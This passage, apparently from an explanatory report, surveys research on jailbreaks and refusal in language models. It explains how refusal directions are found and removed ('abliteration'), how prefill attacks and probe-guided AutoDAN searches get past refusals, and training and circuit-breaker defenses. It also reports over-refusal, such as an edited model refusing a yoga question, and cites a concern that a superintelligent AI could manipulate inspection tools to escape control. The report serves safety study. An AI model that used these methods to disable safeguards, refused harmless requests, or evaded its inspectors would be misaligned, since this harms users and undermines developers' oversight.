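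Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many. The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust to changes of up to 4, a detector can reject any image that has a differently labeled neighbor within 4. If an attacker changes a cat photo by up to 8, some image halfway between the original and the altered photo is within 4 of both, and the classifier must label it "cat". If the detector accepts the altered photo, that photo has the same label as the halfway image, so the label is right. The detector also rejects some ordinary photos on which the classifier isn't robust.

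The first construction is impractical because searching all nearby images would take far too long, but Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a new detector is as good as its designers say, it can be turned into a very slow classifier that is just as robust at half the distance. If that classifier would be far better than any that researchers have built, either the designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification or their claim is wrong.

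He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than the best known. The table shows four, including three from the groups above.

| Detector | Test images | Largest change (ε) | Accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
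| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞ of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Raghuram and colleagues (2021) | CIFAR-10 | L2 of 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |

Tramèr's accuracy figures are cautious. Raghuram and colleagues' detector mislabeled 5% of ordinary images, missed up to 19% of attacks and wrongly flagged up to 20% of ordinary images. Tramèr subtracted all three rates from 100%, although some of these errors probably overlap. Raghuram and colleagues had tested their detector with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr thought a stronger attack would probably break it. Most of the other detectors' designers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack.

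The weak point in Tramèr's argument is computing time. A classifier with unlimited computing time might be much more robust, which would make the implied classifiers less surprising. He says he doesn't know, but he points to evidence that robustness depends more on the amount of training data than on computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. The prediction also fits the few defenses with mathematically proven robustness. On CIFAR-10, the best such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at an L∞ distance of 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255.

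### What carries over to language models

Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply directly to jailbreaks. It requires a starting input, a correct label and a distance, but someone writing a jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to any particular text. His plausibility check therefore can't show that a claim about a jailbreak detector is too good to be true. Tramèr noted a similar gap for images: the theorem doesn't cover attacks that add a sticker to part of a picture, because the usual measure of a sticker's size doesn't behave like a distance. Jailbreaks are also harder to defend against, since a language-model detector has to handle anything a user can type, while image detectors failed even though they had to handle only small changes to ordinary photos. A jailbreak can be a well-written paragraph of a kind the model sees every day, so a detector that looks for unusual activations may find none.

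Attackers of a hosted language model don't have its weights or the probe's, so they have much less access than Carlini and Wagner gave their attackers. Metzen and colleagues noted in 2017 that a company often has to show users a classifier's labels but can usually keep the detector's output to itself. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, warn against depending on such secrecy. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Cryptographers do keep their keys secret, but they can replace a leaked key with an unrelated one, whereas a retrained probe will probably resemble the old one, as Carlini and Wagner's separately trained detectors resembled each other.

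Schwinn and colleagues note that automatic search could generally break any undefended image classifier, but typically falls well short of 100% success even on undefended language models. This protects language models from some attackers, but it also makes tests of their defenses less reliable. Image researchers could check an attack by removing the limit on how much it could change the picture. The attack should then always succeed, because it could replace a cat with a truck, so a failure meant something was wrong with the test. Attacks on language models have no limit on the input to begin with, and they still fail unless people put a lot of work into them. When a developer reports that automatic attacks did not get past a probe, the result may therefore be as uninformative as Ma and colleagues' failed attack.

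The best reason to expect better results with language models is still Zou and colleagues' argument that a harmful answer depends on the same internal content whichever attack produces it. The image experiments didn't test this, because their detectors were built to detect tampering rather than harmful content. But a probe is a learned function that makes mistakes, so an attacker can search for inputs that lead the model to give a harmful answer and the probe to miss it. Researchers have since tried this.

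Success is also harder to measure for language models than for images, partly because people disagree about what counts as harmful, as Schwinn and colleagues point out. Carlini and Wagner could measure a detector's value with a single number, how much more an attacker had to distort an image to evade it. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is how much less useful the harmful answer becomes, which Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate with their science questions.

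## How is refusal represented inside a language model?

The image detectors looked for signs that someone had tampered with a picture. Researchers who study language models have looked for something more specific, the activations that make a model refuse. If they find these activations, they can see how a jailbreak changes them and whether any sign of harm remains inside the model when it no longer refuses.

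### One direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each of 13 open-weight chat models. They read the activations at the fixed tokens that the software adds after the user's text, just before the model starts to answer. For each layer and each of these tokens, they averaged the activations for the harmful requests (μ) and for the harmless ones (ν), and subtracted:

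r = μ − ν

This gave many candidate vectors for each model. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while otherwise changing the model's behavior the least.

To check that r controls refusal, Arditi and colleagues edited the activations, which requires the model's weights. In one test they removed the direction from every activation x, at every layer and token. With r̂ as r scaled to length 1, the formula is

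x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In the other test they added the whole vector to the activations of harmless requests, at the layer it came from:

x′ = x + r

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (5, 2) and a harmless average of (1, 5). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives r = (4, −3), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.8, −0.6). A harmful request with activation (5, 0) extends 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 0 = 4 along r̂. Removing the direction leaves (5, 0) − 4 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1.8, 2.4), which has no extent along r̂ and is otherwise unchanged. A harmless request with activation (1, 3) has an extent of −1 along r̂. Adding r changes its activation to (5, 0), the same as the harmful request's original activation.

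Both tests worked on all 13 models, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and give harmful answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for the benefits of yoga, one model declined, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". A later replication in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found a weaker effect, in which removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

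An edit that broke a model would also stop it from refusing, so Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models' other abilities. On tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics, 11 of the 13 edited models scored within the margin of error of the originals. The largest Llama 3 model scored 79.8% on general knowledge after the edit and 79.9% before. Scores consistently fell on TruthfulQA, which covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories. The same Llama 3 model dropped from 61.8% to 59.5%. Lower scores there aren't surprising, because some of the questions are close to ones that models refuse.

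The direction doesn't account for every refusal. The edited Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights gave harmful answers to 63% of requests in one benchmark, but to only 4% when the developer's default instructions came before the request. Alibaba's Qwen models showed no such gap.

Arditi and colleagues also examined a single jailbreak on a single model, the smallest Qwen model. The jailbreak was a string of gibberish that made the model comply when added after a harmful request. With the string in place, the activations extended about as little along the refusal direction as they did for harmless requests. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention (the mechanism by which a layer takes in information from earlier tokens) from the request to the string.

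They called their result an existence proof and said that the meaning of the direction remained unclear. It might represent refusal itself, or a concept such as "harm" or "danger". The yoga answer fits either reading, because the added vector may have made the model treat the request as dangerous, or it may have made the model start refusing and then supply a reason.

### More than one direction

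Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal, but their method could not show that it was the only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others. They started from a random direction and used gradients to adjust it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. The resulting directions were at least about as effective as the difference of averages, and did about 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores.

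The search also found whole regions of such directions, which Wollschläger and colleagues call cones. A cone contains every mixture of a set of perpendicular directions that uses a positive amount of each. Two directions produce a quarter of a plane, and three produce an eighth of a three-dimensional space. In models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, the researchers found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal, though more of the sampled directions worked poorly as they added dimensions. Larger models in the Qwen family supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because their activations have more numbers in them.

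Perpendicular directions might still be part of the same mechanism. Removing one at an early layer doesn't change the activations along the other at that layer, but later layers compute from the edited activations and may write less of the other direction. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen. They then searched for directions that did not affect each other at any layer and found several. In a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, removing several of these together produced more harmful answers than removing any one, and removing four or more was more effective than removing the original refusal direction. They also used the weights to search for text that suppressed one of the new directions. This text jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so what a user types can affect activations along at least one of these directions.

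Wollschläger and colleagues produced the target answers for their search by removing or adding the original direction. The new directions may therefore be more alike than they would have been with independent targets, a weakness the researchers partly acknowledge.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model represents refusal differently depending on the reason for refusing. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, which included hate speech, help with crime, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions too vague to answer, and harmless requests that sound harmful. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions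 almost always score close to 0, so these directions overlapped a lot but were not the same. The safety categories were more similar to one another than to the categories about vague or impossible requests.

When Joad and colleagues added each of the 11 directions in a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, the refusal rate rose to at least 92% on harmful requests and at least 93% on harmless ones. The refusals differed mostly in wording. A direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it mention that it was an AI, and one from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

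Removing directions gave a different result. In the same Gemma model, removing a direction computed from a single category undid at most 14% of the refusals in a mixed set of harmful requests, whereas removing one computed from all 11 categories undid 81%. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from four collections, which may be one reason a single direction worked so well for them. Joad and colleagues offer an explanation based on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A small set of entries appeared in every category of refusal, and many others appeared in only one or a few.

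So "the refusal direction" is a useful summary of something more complicated. It is often good enough for turning refusal off, but the simplification matters more to a developer who wants to rely on the direction as a sign of harm, because a model can also refuse a request for being vague.

### Harm is not the same as refusal

Zhao and colleagues found that activations separate by whether the request is harmful at the last token of the user's text, and by whether the model refuses a few tokens later. To test whether the two signals do different things, they computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. In the Llama 2 model, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so measuring refusal alone could not distinguish their effects.

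They therefore changed the question. After a harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer with an affirmative word if so and "No" if not. The correct answer, "No", now also resembled a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction made the model switch to the affirmative word, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. This suggests that the model refused the yoga request first and gave the danger as a reason afterwards.

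Refusal also depends on the fixed tokens that normally follow a request. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in one model, from 98% to 81% in another and from 96% to 59% in the third. The requests were the same, so the models seem to form much of the refusal at those last few tokens.

Later work supports the separation in some models but not in all. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model. It found that the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests was modest and peaked in the middle layers, while the change in activations that accompanied refusal grew much larger in the late layers. The cosine similarity between the two was at most 0.10 at every layer. *HARC* found the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly perpendicular only in certain layers of its two models.

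*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeated Zhao and colleagues' question test with stricter controls. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. It seemed to reverse 23% in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, but comparison with a random direction of the same size reduced that to none. The paper also examined what refusal depends on in four models. It found evidence that refusal depended on harm in two of them, but the evidence came from an intervention in only one. The third model's refusals depended on broader moral content, and the fourth's could have depended on either.

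### Complying with a request that registers as harmful

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied the prefill attack, a jailbreak that separates harm from refusal especially cleanly. The attacker begins the model's reply with a few words of agreement, and the model continues from there. This takes no optimization and almost no money, but the attacker has to control the start of the reply. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do that, while the developer of a hosted model can disallow it.

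Kwon trained a probe on each of four small models, using the activations at the last token before the reply to estimate how likely a request was to be harmful.

| Model | Weights | Harmful requests refused, no attack | Refused under attack | Probe's average score for requests the model then answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 100% | 3% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 98% | 5% | 0.98 |
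| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 63% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 100% | 0% | 0.91 |

For comparison, harmless requests to the smallest Qwen model scored about 0.06. Under the attack, that model's refusals distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones no better than chance (an AUC of 0.51). Refusal also fell in larger models, from 98% to 24% in one with 7 billion weights and from 100% to 15% in one with 14 billion.

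Kwon points out that the high scores are less remarkable than they look. Activations depend only on the text so far, so words placed in the reply cannot change the activations on the request, and the probe would have given the same scores without the attack. The experiment does show that the models represented these requests as strongly harmful, so a weak signal doesn't explain why they complied.

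The signal still had some influence on refusal. When Kwon used a milder opening, the smallest Qwen model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and the probe's score predicted which ones somewhat better than chance. Adding the harm direction back during the first half of the reply restored refusal on 42% of harmful requests, as much as adding it throughout. Adding it during the second half restored refusal on only 6%. In a related test, the harm direction restored refusal on 48% of requests and random directions of the same size on 14%, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

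Kwon argues that the forced words work mainly because a language model continues text in the way it began. To test this, Kwon took a version of the smallest Qwen model without safety training and blocked the early part of its reply from attending to the forced words. The share of replies with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% when Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other tokens. Since this model had no trained refusals to suppress, the attack must rely largely on something that all language models do.

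### Why this matters to a defender

If a jailbroken model answers a dangerous request while its activations still register harm, the developer can detect that signal with a probe and stop the answer. An attacker then has to get past the probe as well as the refusal training. Activations would add little to what the model's behavior shows if every jailbreak instead made dangerous requests register as harmless. *HARC* proposes repairing the separation between recognizing harm and refusing by tying the two directions together.

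How often the harm signal survives depends on the attack. Zhao and colleagues found that rewriting a request with persuasion techniques sometimes made it register as harmless, whereas gibberish strings and prompt templates mostly suppressed refusal. A detector they built from the harm signal caught between 42% and 75% of the successful persuasion attacks, depending on the model. For plainly worded harmful requests that the models had answered, it caught 94% in the Llama 2 model but only 59% and 55% in the other two. So some of the requests that models wrongly accept do not clearly register as harmful.

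The detector's best result came from fine-tuned models. After Zhao and colleagues trained a model on up to 400 examples of compliance, it accepted harmful requests, but its harm signal for new harmful requests was almost unchanged. If this holds for heavier training, a developer that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model could keep monitoring it after it stops refusing such requests.

Kwon's probe shows that good results on familiar data can mislead. It gave harmful requests an average score of 0.97 when they resembled its training data, but 0.49 when they came from another collection, which is close to useless at an ordinary threshold. Adding a second source of harmful examples to the training data raised its false-positive rate on harmless but alarming questions from 12% to 64%. How probes perform as part of a product is a separate question, as is how they perform against attackers trying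 to lower their scores, which none of the jailbreaks in these experiments tried to do.

### What the interventions establish

Editing a model's activations gives stronger evidence of how it represents refusal than reading them does, especially if researchers compare the edit with one of the same size in a random direction. Even with that comparison, the edit may push activations to values that no ordinary text produces.

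| Study | Size of models (weights) | Shown by editing activations | Still a correlation or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 1.8 to 72 billion | One direction can turn refusal on and off | What the direction represents |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | 1.5 to 14 billion | Many directions can do this, some without affecting each other | Which of them ordinary refusals use |
| Zhao and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion | The harmfulness direction changes a model's judgment of harm; the refusal direction generally does not | That jailbroken requests still register as harmful |
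| Joad and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion | Directions from most categories of refusal cause similar refusals when added | Whether each category has a mechanism of its own |
| Kwon | 1.5 to 3.8 billion, with some tests at 7 and 14 billion | Restoring the harm signal early in a reply partly restores refusal | That a strong harm signal accompanies compliance |

The evidence for a single controlling direction comes from the widest range of model sizes. The evidence that harm and refusal are separate comes mostly from models with fewer than 15 billion weights, and it disappeared under a stricter control in the Llama test. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with more than 70 billion weights, which might behave differently because their circuitry is more redundant. Anthropic's preliminary bomb-spelling experiment on a Claude Haiku model is some evidence that harm and refusal are linked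 in a commercial model too.

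## Has understanding refusal helped attackers more than defenders?

To show that one direction controls refusal, Arditi and colleagues had to switch refusal off, so their evidence was also a working jailbreak, and they presented it as one. Anyone with a model's weights can make the same change permanent and share the altered model. Defenders later used what researchers had learned to train models whose refusals are harder to switch off, but researchers have tested this only on fairly small models.

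### Models with refusal removed

Hobbyists call this edit abliteration, and many share the results on Hugging Face, a site for distributing open-weight models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) examines ten open-weight models and reports that other people had already published versions of nine of them with refusal removed. It also compares recent models from four families with their predecessors and concludes that removal had not become uniformly harder.

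The same study shows how little one researcher can achieve by withholding a model. The author did not release edited versions of a Gemma 2 model, because Google's terms forbid attempts to get around its safety filters, but someone else's edited version was already on Hugging Face. The author did release five edited versions of the tenth model, OLMo 2, which seem to be the first published for that model. Downloading them requires an account, which leaves a record of who has them, but approval is automatic.

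*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives larger numbers. The researchers searched Hugging Face, sorted the results with a language model, and found 12,360 repositories (shared folders of files) connected with removing safeguards. Only 3,471 of these held original uncensored models, while 8,164 held compressed copies and the rest held merged models or harmful training data. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended an uncensored model.

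These counts don't measure how many people used the refusal direction. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that the number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face grew from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. Arditi and colleagues didn't publish their paper on the direction until 2024, so the people who made the early models must have used other methods, most likely fine-tuning. Some of the later growth may be due to the easier edit of removing the refusal direction, but the total would probably have risen anyway because there were more open-weight models to alter.

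### What the edit added to fine-tuning

Arditi and colleagues considered whether their work would enable new harms. Several groups had already shown in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmful examples removes a model's safeguards, sometimes with little loss of ability. Arditi and colleagues also cite Qi and colleagues (2023), among others, for the finding that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the training data is harmless. An attacker with the weights could therefore remove safeguards without knowing how refusal works.

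The edit made removing refusal easier because it requires only a list of requests, while fine-tuning requires examples of harmful answers and a training run. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the edit costs under $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights. They wrote that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open-weight models but does not substantially change the risk of releasing them.

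The evidence supports them, though they had an interest in saying so. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, an edited Qwen model with 7 billion weights gave harmful answers 79% of the time. An earlier attack did equally well, but it had to search for a separate string of gibberish for every request, while the edit was a single change that worked for all of them. The developer's default instructions made the edit less effective on Llama 2 models, but someone running the model at home can leave them out.

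The difficulty of the edit also matters less than it seems, because only one person has to make it. After someone uploads an altered model, everyone else can download it without knowing what a refusal direction is. With the easier method, altered versions of a new model probably appear sooner and in greater variety. This helps attackers, but much less than the ability to remove refusal at all, which they already had.

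The finding gave defenders a clearer warning that refusal training does little to protect released weights. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called technical safeguards for open-weight models immature. It cited recent evidence that removing harmful topics from a model's original training data may be more robust. Switching off refusal can't make a model reveal dangerous information it never learned.

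### Using a probe to search for jailbreaks

Attackers can also use refusal signals to find jailbreak prompts. *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026) modifies AutoDAN, a program that rewrites a jailbreak template over many rounds and keeps the most promising versions. AutoDAN normally scores each version by running it through the whole model. Collu and colleagues instead ran only the early layers and used an activation probe to estimate how likely the model was to refuse. The probes classified new requests with about 99% accuracy well before the final layer.

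They tested three open-weight models on 100 harmful requests each. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 98. The table gives attack success rates, with ranges across probes on different layers.

| Model | Weights | Template without any search | Standard AutoDAN | Search guided by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 34% | 100% | 92–100% |
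| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 4% | 87% | 82–96% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 27 billion | 0% | 89% | 28–82% |

Collu and colleagues report that the probe cut search time by up to 72%. That figure is for the largest model, where a round took 4.8 seconds instead of 17.4 and the attack succeeded 82% of the time instead of 89%. With only 100 requests, chance could explain the difference in success. The saving is per round, so an attacker who needed more rounds would save less overall. Collu and colleagues say their efficiency estimates are imprecise because the number of rounds and the running time of standard AutoDAN varied so much between runs.

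They also checked whether the probe was guiding the search by reversing the search, so that the program kept the prompts the probe considered *most* likely to be refused. This made almost no difference on the two smaller models. The reversed search still succeeded on 90% to 99% of requests against Llama and 89% to 92% against Qwen3Guard. Swapping words for synonyms was apparently enough to break these models, whatever the probe's score.

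The probe seems to have mattered more on the largest model. The search succeeded on only 28% to 32% of requests with a probe on the model's first layer, but on 79% to 82% with probes on its tenth, so it depended on the quality of the signal. However, Collu and colleagues reported the reversed search only for the smaller models, and they tried only a few of the largest model's 64 layers because renting the computers was expensive. The result is decent evidence that activations can speed up one kind of attack on one fairly large model.

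It is less clear who would want this, because running the search requires white-box access, and someone with the weights can remove refusal directly. The prompts are useful mainly if they also work on a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

### Do the findings reach hosted models?

Users can't edit a hosted model. Arditi and colleagues also warned that their findings might not hold for the best proprietary models, and said it was unclear how well prompts developed on open-weight models transfer to hosted ones.

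Collu and colleagues measured transfer between their three models. Prompts they developed on the largest model with the tenth-layer probes worked on 72% to 74% of requests to Llama and about half of those to Qwen3Guard. Standard AutoDAN's prompts worked on 66% and 27%, respectively. But the original template already worked on 34% of requests to Llama without any search.

Someone attacking a hosted model would usually have to transfer prompts from a weaker model to a stronger one. When prompts were transferred from Qwen3Guard to the largest model, probe-guided prompts succeeded on 10% to 38% of requests, depending on the layer, compared with 15% for standard AutoDAN. Most of the probes did better than the standard method. But all three models were open-weight, and the attacker faced no separate classifier or developer reading logs. Collu and colleagues say they only partially explored transfer.

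Some evidence suggests that other attacks built on internal signals can work without access to the target model's internals. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) describe NeuroStrike, an attack that targets the neurons (individual numbers in a model's internal calculations) on which refusal depends. They report high success rates in both white-box and black-box settings. Collu and colleagues list two more attacks that use internal signals, LatentBreak and Subspace Rerouting, and two defenses, JBShield and Activation Boundary Defense, which look for jailbreaks in a model's activations.

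Defenders of hosted models can use findings about refusal in open-weight models more easily than attackers can. Such a finding helps an attacker only if the resulting prompts transfer to the hosted model, while the developer can check directly whether the finding holds inside its own model. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that proprietary developers frequently adopt safeguards first developed on open-weight models.

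### Training a model to refuse in more than one way

Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models is fail-open, like an electric lock that opens when the power goes out. Models may have several refusal directions, but removing one is often enough to make them comply. Coalson and Hong also found that six very different jailbreaks all weakened the same direction, by up to 83%. Arditi and colleagues had shown this weakening for only one jailbreak on one model.

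As a remedy, Coalson and Hong train the model to refuse without the directions it already uses. In each of ten rounds, they use the gradient method that Wollschläger and colleagues developed to find a direction that controls refusal in the current model. They then remove that direction, and all those from earlier rounds, from the activations while the model processes harmful requests, and train it to refuse anyway, so it has to develop another way of refusing.

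They have to remove the directions together, because removing them one after another can put back part of what an earlier step took out. Suppose an activation is (4, 3, 2) and the two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing the first leaves (0, 3, 2). Removing the second from that leaves (−1.44, 1.08, 2), which again extends along the first. Coalson and Hong avoid this by computing a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix Q, that cover the same space as the originals. They then replace each activation h with

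h′ = h − QQᵀh

In the example, the perpendicular directions are the first two axes, and the result is (0, 0, 2). The model can still use the third number to refuse.

Training this way could easily produce a model that refuses everything. Coalson and Hong therefore add a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests, so the training minimizes

failure to refuse harmful requests + λ × change in answers to harmless ones

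where λ sets how much the second part counts. Without the penalty, a Gemma model with 2 billion weights answered only 41% of harmless requests. With λ at 2, it answered 95%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.1% to 1.8%. They chose a λ of 1.

Coalson and Hong tested the method on five models with 2 to 14 billion weights. They reran three of the six attacks against each defended model, so those attacks could adapt to the defense. The average attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with about 28% for the original models. The next lowest rate was 2.1%, for latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while its activations are perturbed in the worst way found. That difference could be due to chance. DeepRefusal, which also trains a model to refuse with refusal directions removed, but removes only one, had a rate of 3.3%.

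The new method's advantage over latent adversarial training was that it refused fewer harmless requests. Its models answered 88.5% of them, compared with 77.6% for latent adversarial training and about 95% for the original models. Most of the new method's drop came from harmless questions that sound alarming, for which the share answered fell from 92% to 80%. Coalson and Hong had trained on 200 other questions from the same collection, which probably helped their score.

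Coalson and Hong also checked whether the refusals had several independent causes. In the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate from 0% to only 1%. When they trained another version by removing only the newest direction in each round, removing all of its directions raised the rate to 97%. No jailbreak suppressed all of the first five directions at once. The last five were almost inactive on every kind of prompt, so the model probably had fewer than ten working refusal directions. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds taught it to refuse in ways that no single direction captures.

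The method's effectiveness varied by attack and by model. An attack that scrambles the word order of a request still succeeded 21.5% of the time against a Gemma model with 9 billion weights. When the attacker could write the start of the answer, the Llama 3 model complied with more than 80% of harmful requests, though three of the other models complied with at most 5.5%. Coalson and Hong did not test models trained to reason at length before answering, which they say may refuse by different mechanisms.

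The method also offers limited protection to open-weight models. Removing a newly computed direction from the Llama 3 model still led to harmful answers on 17% of requests, compared with 93% for the original model. Switching off neurons also worked on some of the trained models, but it reduced their general ability more. Getting harmful answers to 85% of requests lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary questions by about 19%, while three of the four original models had lost less than 8%. Coalson and Hong did not test an attacker who fine-tunes the model, which was the cheap alternative before anyone knew about the refusal direction. The method is therefore most promising for hosted models, where attackers can only send prompts.

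### Should researchers publish findings like these?

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The defender's advantage of interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that interpretability, the study of how models work internally, generally helps safety more than it helps people build more powerful systems. He borrowed the idea from biosecurity. Creating a dangerous virus to study it is certain to create danger but may not lead to a cure, whereas a vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without creating a new threat. He thought interpretability was more like the vaccine.

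He gave six reasons. Better tools help safety immediately, while using them to improve a model takes further work. They don't require a more powerful model, they work during training, before release, and they tend to carry over from one type of network to another. If researchers could automate the tools, they might be fast enough to catch dangerous behavior as it develops, though he was unsure. And safety probably requires understanding a system in detail, whereas developers can improve its abilities by trial and error.

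Hobbhahn compared safety with capabilities, and a jailbreak doesn't make a model more capable, so his argument doesn't establish who should benefit from refusal research. His first reason favors attackers here, because the attack was ready as soon as Arditi and colleagues published it, while the defenses needed more research and new training. He also allowed that understanding one specific phenomenon very well might give defenders almost no advantage, and the refusal direction is a good example of such a phenomenon.

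Hobbhahn cited Neel Nanda's analysis of how small networks learn arithmetic as an example of work that might speed up progress in capabilities. Nanda, who later supervised Arditi and colleagues' project, objected in the comments that studies of toy models were among the least worrying, since any effect on capabilities would be indirect and hard to predict. Hobbhahn agreed that the work was clearly beneficial overall.

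Peter S. Park objected that Hobbhahn had left out the adversary, a superintelligent AI that could read about the tools meant to inspect it and learn to manipulate them. He proposed keeping research on such tools in an encrypted or offline library, and favored tools that reveal a lot and have not been posted online. Another commenter thought the two were arguing about different risks, since Hobbhahn was worried about speeding up AI and Park about AI escaping control.

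Park's objection applies to jailbreaks if a human attacker replaces the AI. A developer who publishes the details of a detector helps attackers build a copy to practice on. The objection is weaker against publishing the refusal direction, because attackers with the weights could already remove refusal and those without them can't edit the model. The method would also have been hard to keep secret, since it consists mostly of subtracting one average from another.

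Publication also led to research that either side could use. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) credits Arditi and colleagues with setting off a wave of research on how safety training works. It compares seven jailbreak methods on five models and finds that jailbreaks strengthen the parts of a model that produce agreement and weaken those that produce refusal. An attacker could try to weaken the refusal parts further, and a developer could reinforce them.

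Attackers have gained more than defenders so far on open-weight models, though mostly in convenience. On hosted models, defenders can probably make more use of the findings than attackers can, but the evidence for their defenses still comes from much smaller open-weight models.

| Finding | Who has used it to attack | Who has used it to defend or explain | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one direction can stop refusal | People who publish open-weight models with refusal removed | Coalson and Hong, to train models that refuse without it | Attack: the weights. Defense: the weights, and control over which version people use |
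| Early layers show whether a model will refuse | Collu and colleagues, to speed up a search for jailbreaks | Collu and colleagues suggest early detection but did not test it | Attack: white-box access to a substitute, then black-box access to the target. Defense: the activations of the model in use |
| Different jailbreaks weaken the same direction | The designers of Subspace Rerouting, who search for prompts that avoid refusal | Coalson and Hong, to decide what to reinforce | Attack: white-box access during the search. Defense: white-box access during training |
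| A small share of a model's parts matters most for refusal | The designers of NeuroStrike | He and colleagues, to explain how jailbreaks work | White-box access to find the parts; Coalson and Hong say NeuroStrike also works in black-box settings |

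## Do circuit breakers hold up under attack?

Coalson and Hong trained models to refuse in more ways, but the models were still able to write harmful answers. Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers to interrupt the harmful answer itself. A jailbreak might still get the model to start one, but the model should be unable to finish it. They described this as removing a model's "ability to produce harmful outputs". Other researchers began testing that claim within weeks.

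### How representation rerouting works

The version that Zou and colleagues tested most, representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which they generated with a language model that had no safeguards. They discarded examples that closely resembled requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to test on. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound alarming.

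Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, which made it harder to train, because its activations when it was about to refuse were those of a refusal, not of a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the request from some examples and kept only the answer, so that the activations would be closer to those of a jailbroken model. They also added refusals to Llama 3's retain set so that it would keep refusing.

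Training starts with two identical copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other learns. Both read the same text, and the training program compares their activations at two layers. For harmful text, it penalizes the new copy for having activations that point the same way as the original's:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′))

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the new one and cos is their cosine similarity. For text in the retain set, the program penalizes any change at all:

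retain loss = ‖h − h′‖

This is the ordinary distance between the two vectors. The total loss is a weighted sum of the rerouting and retain losses, with weights that change during training. At step t of T, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T, where α sets the overall strength. All the weight is on rerouting at the start, and the two weights are equal at the end.

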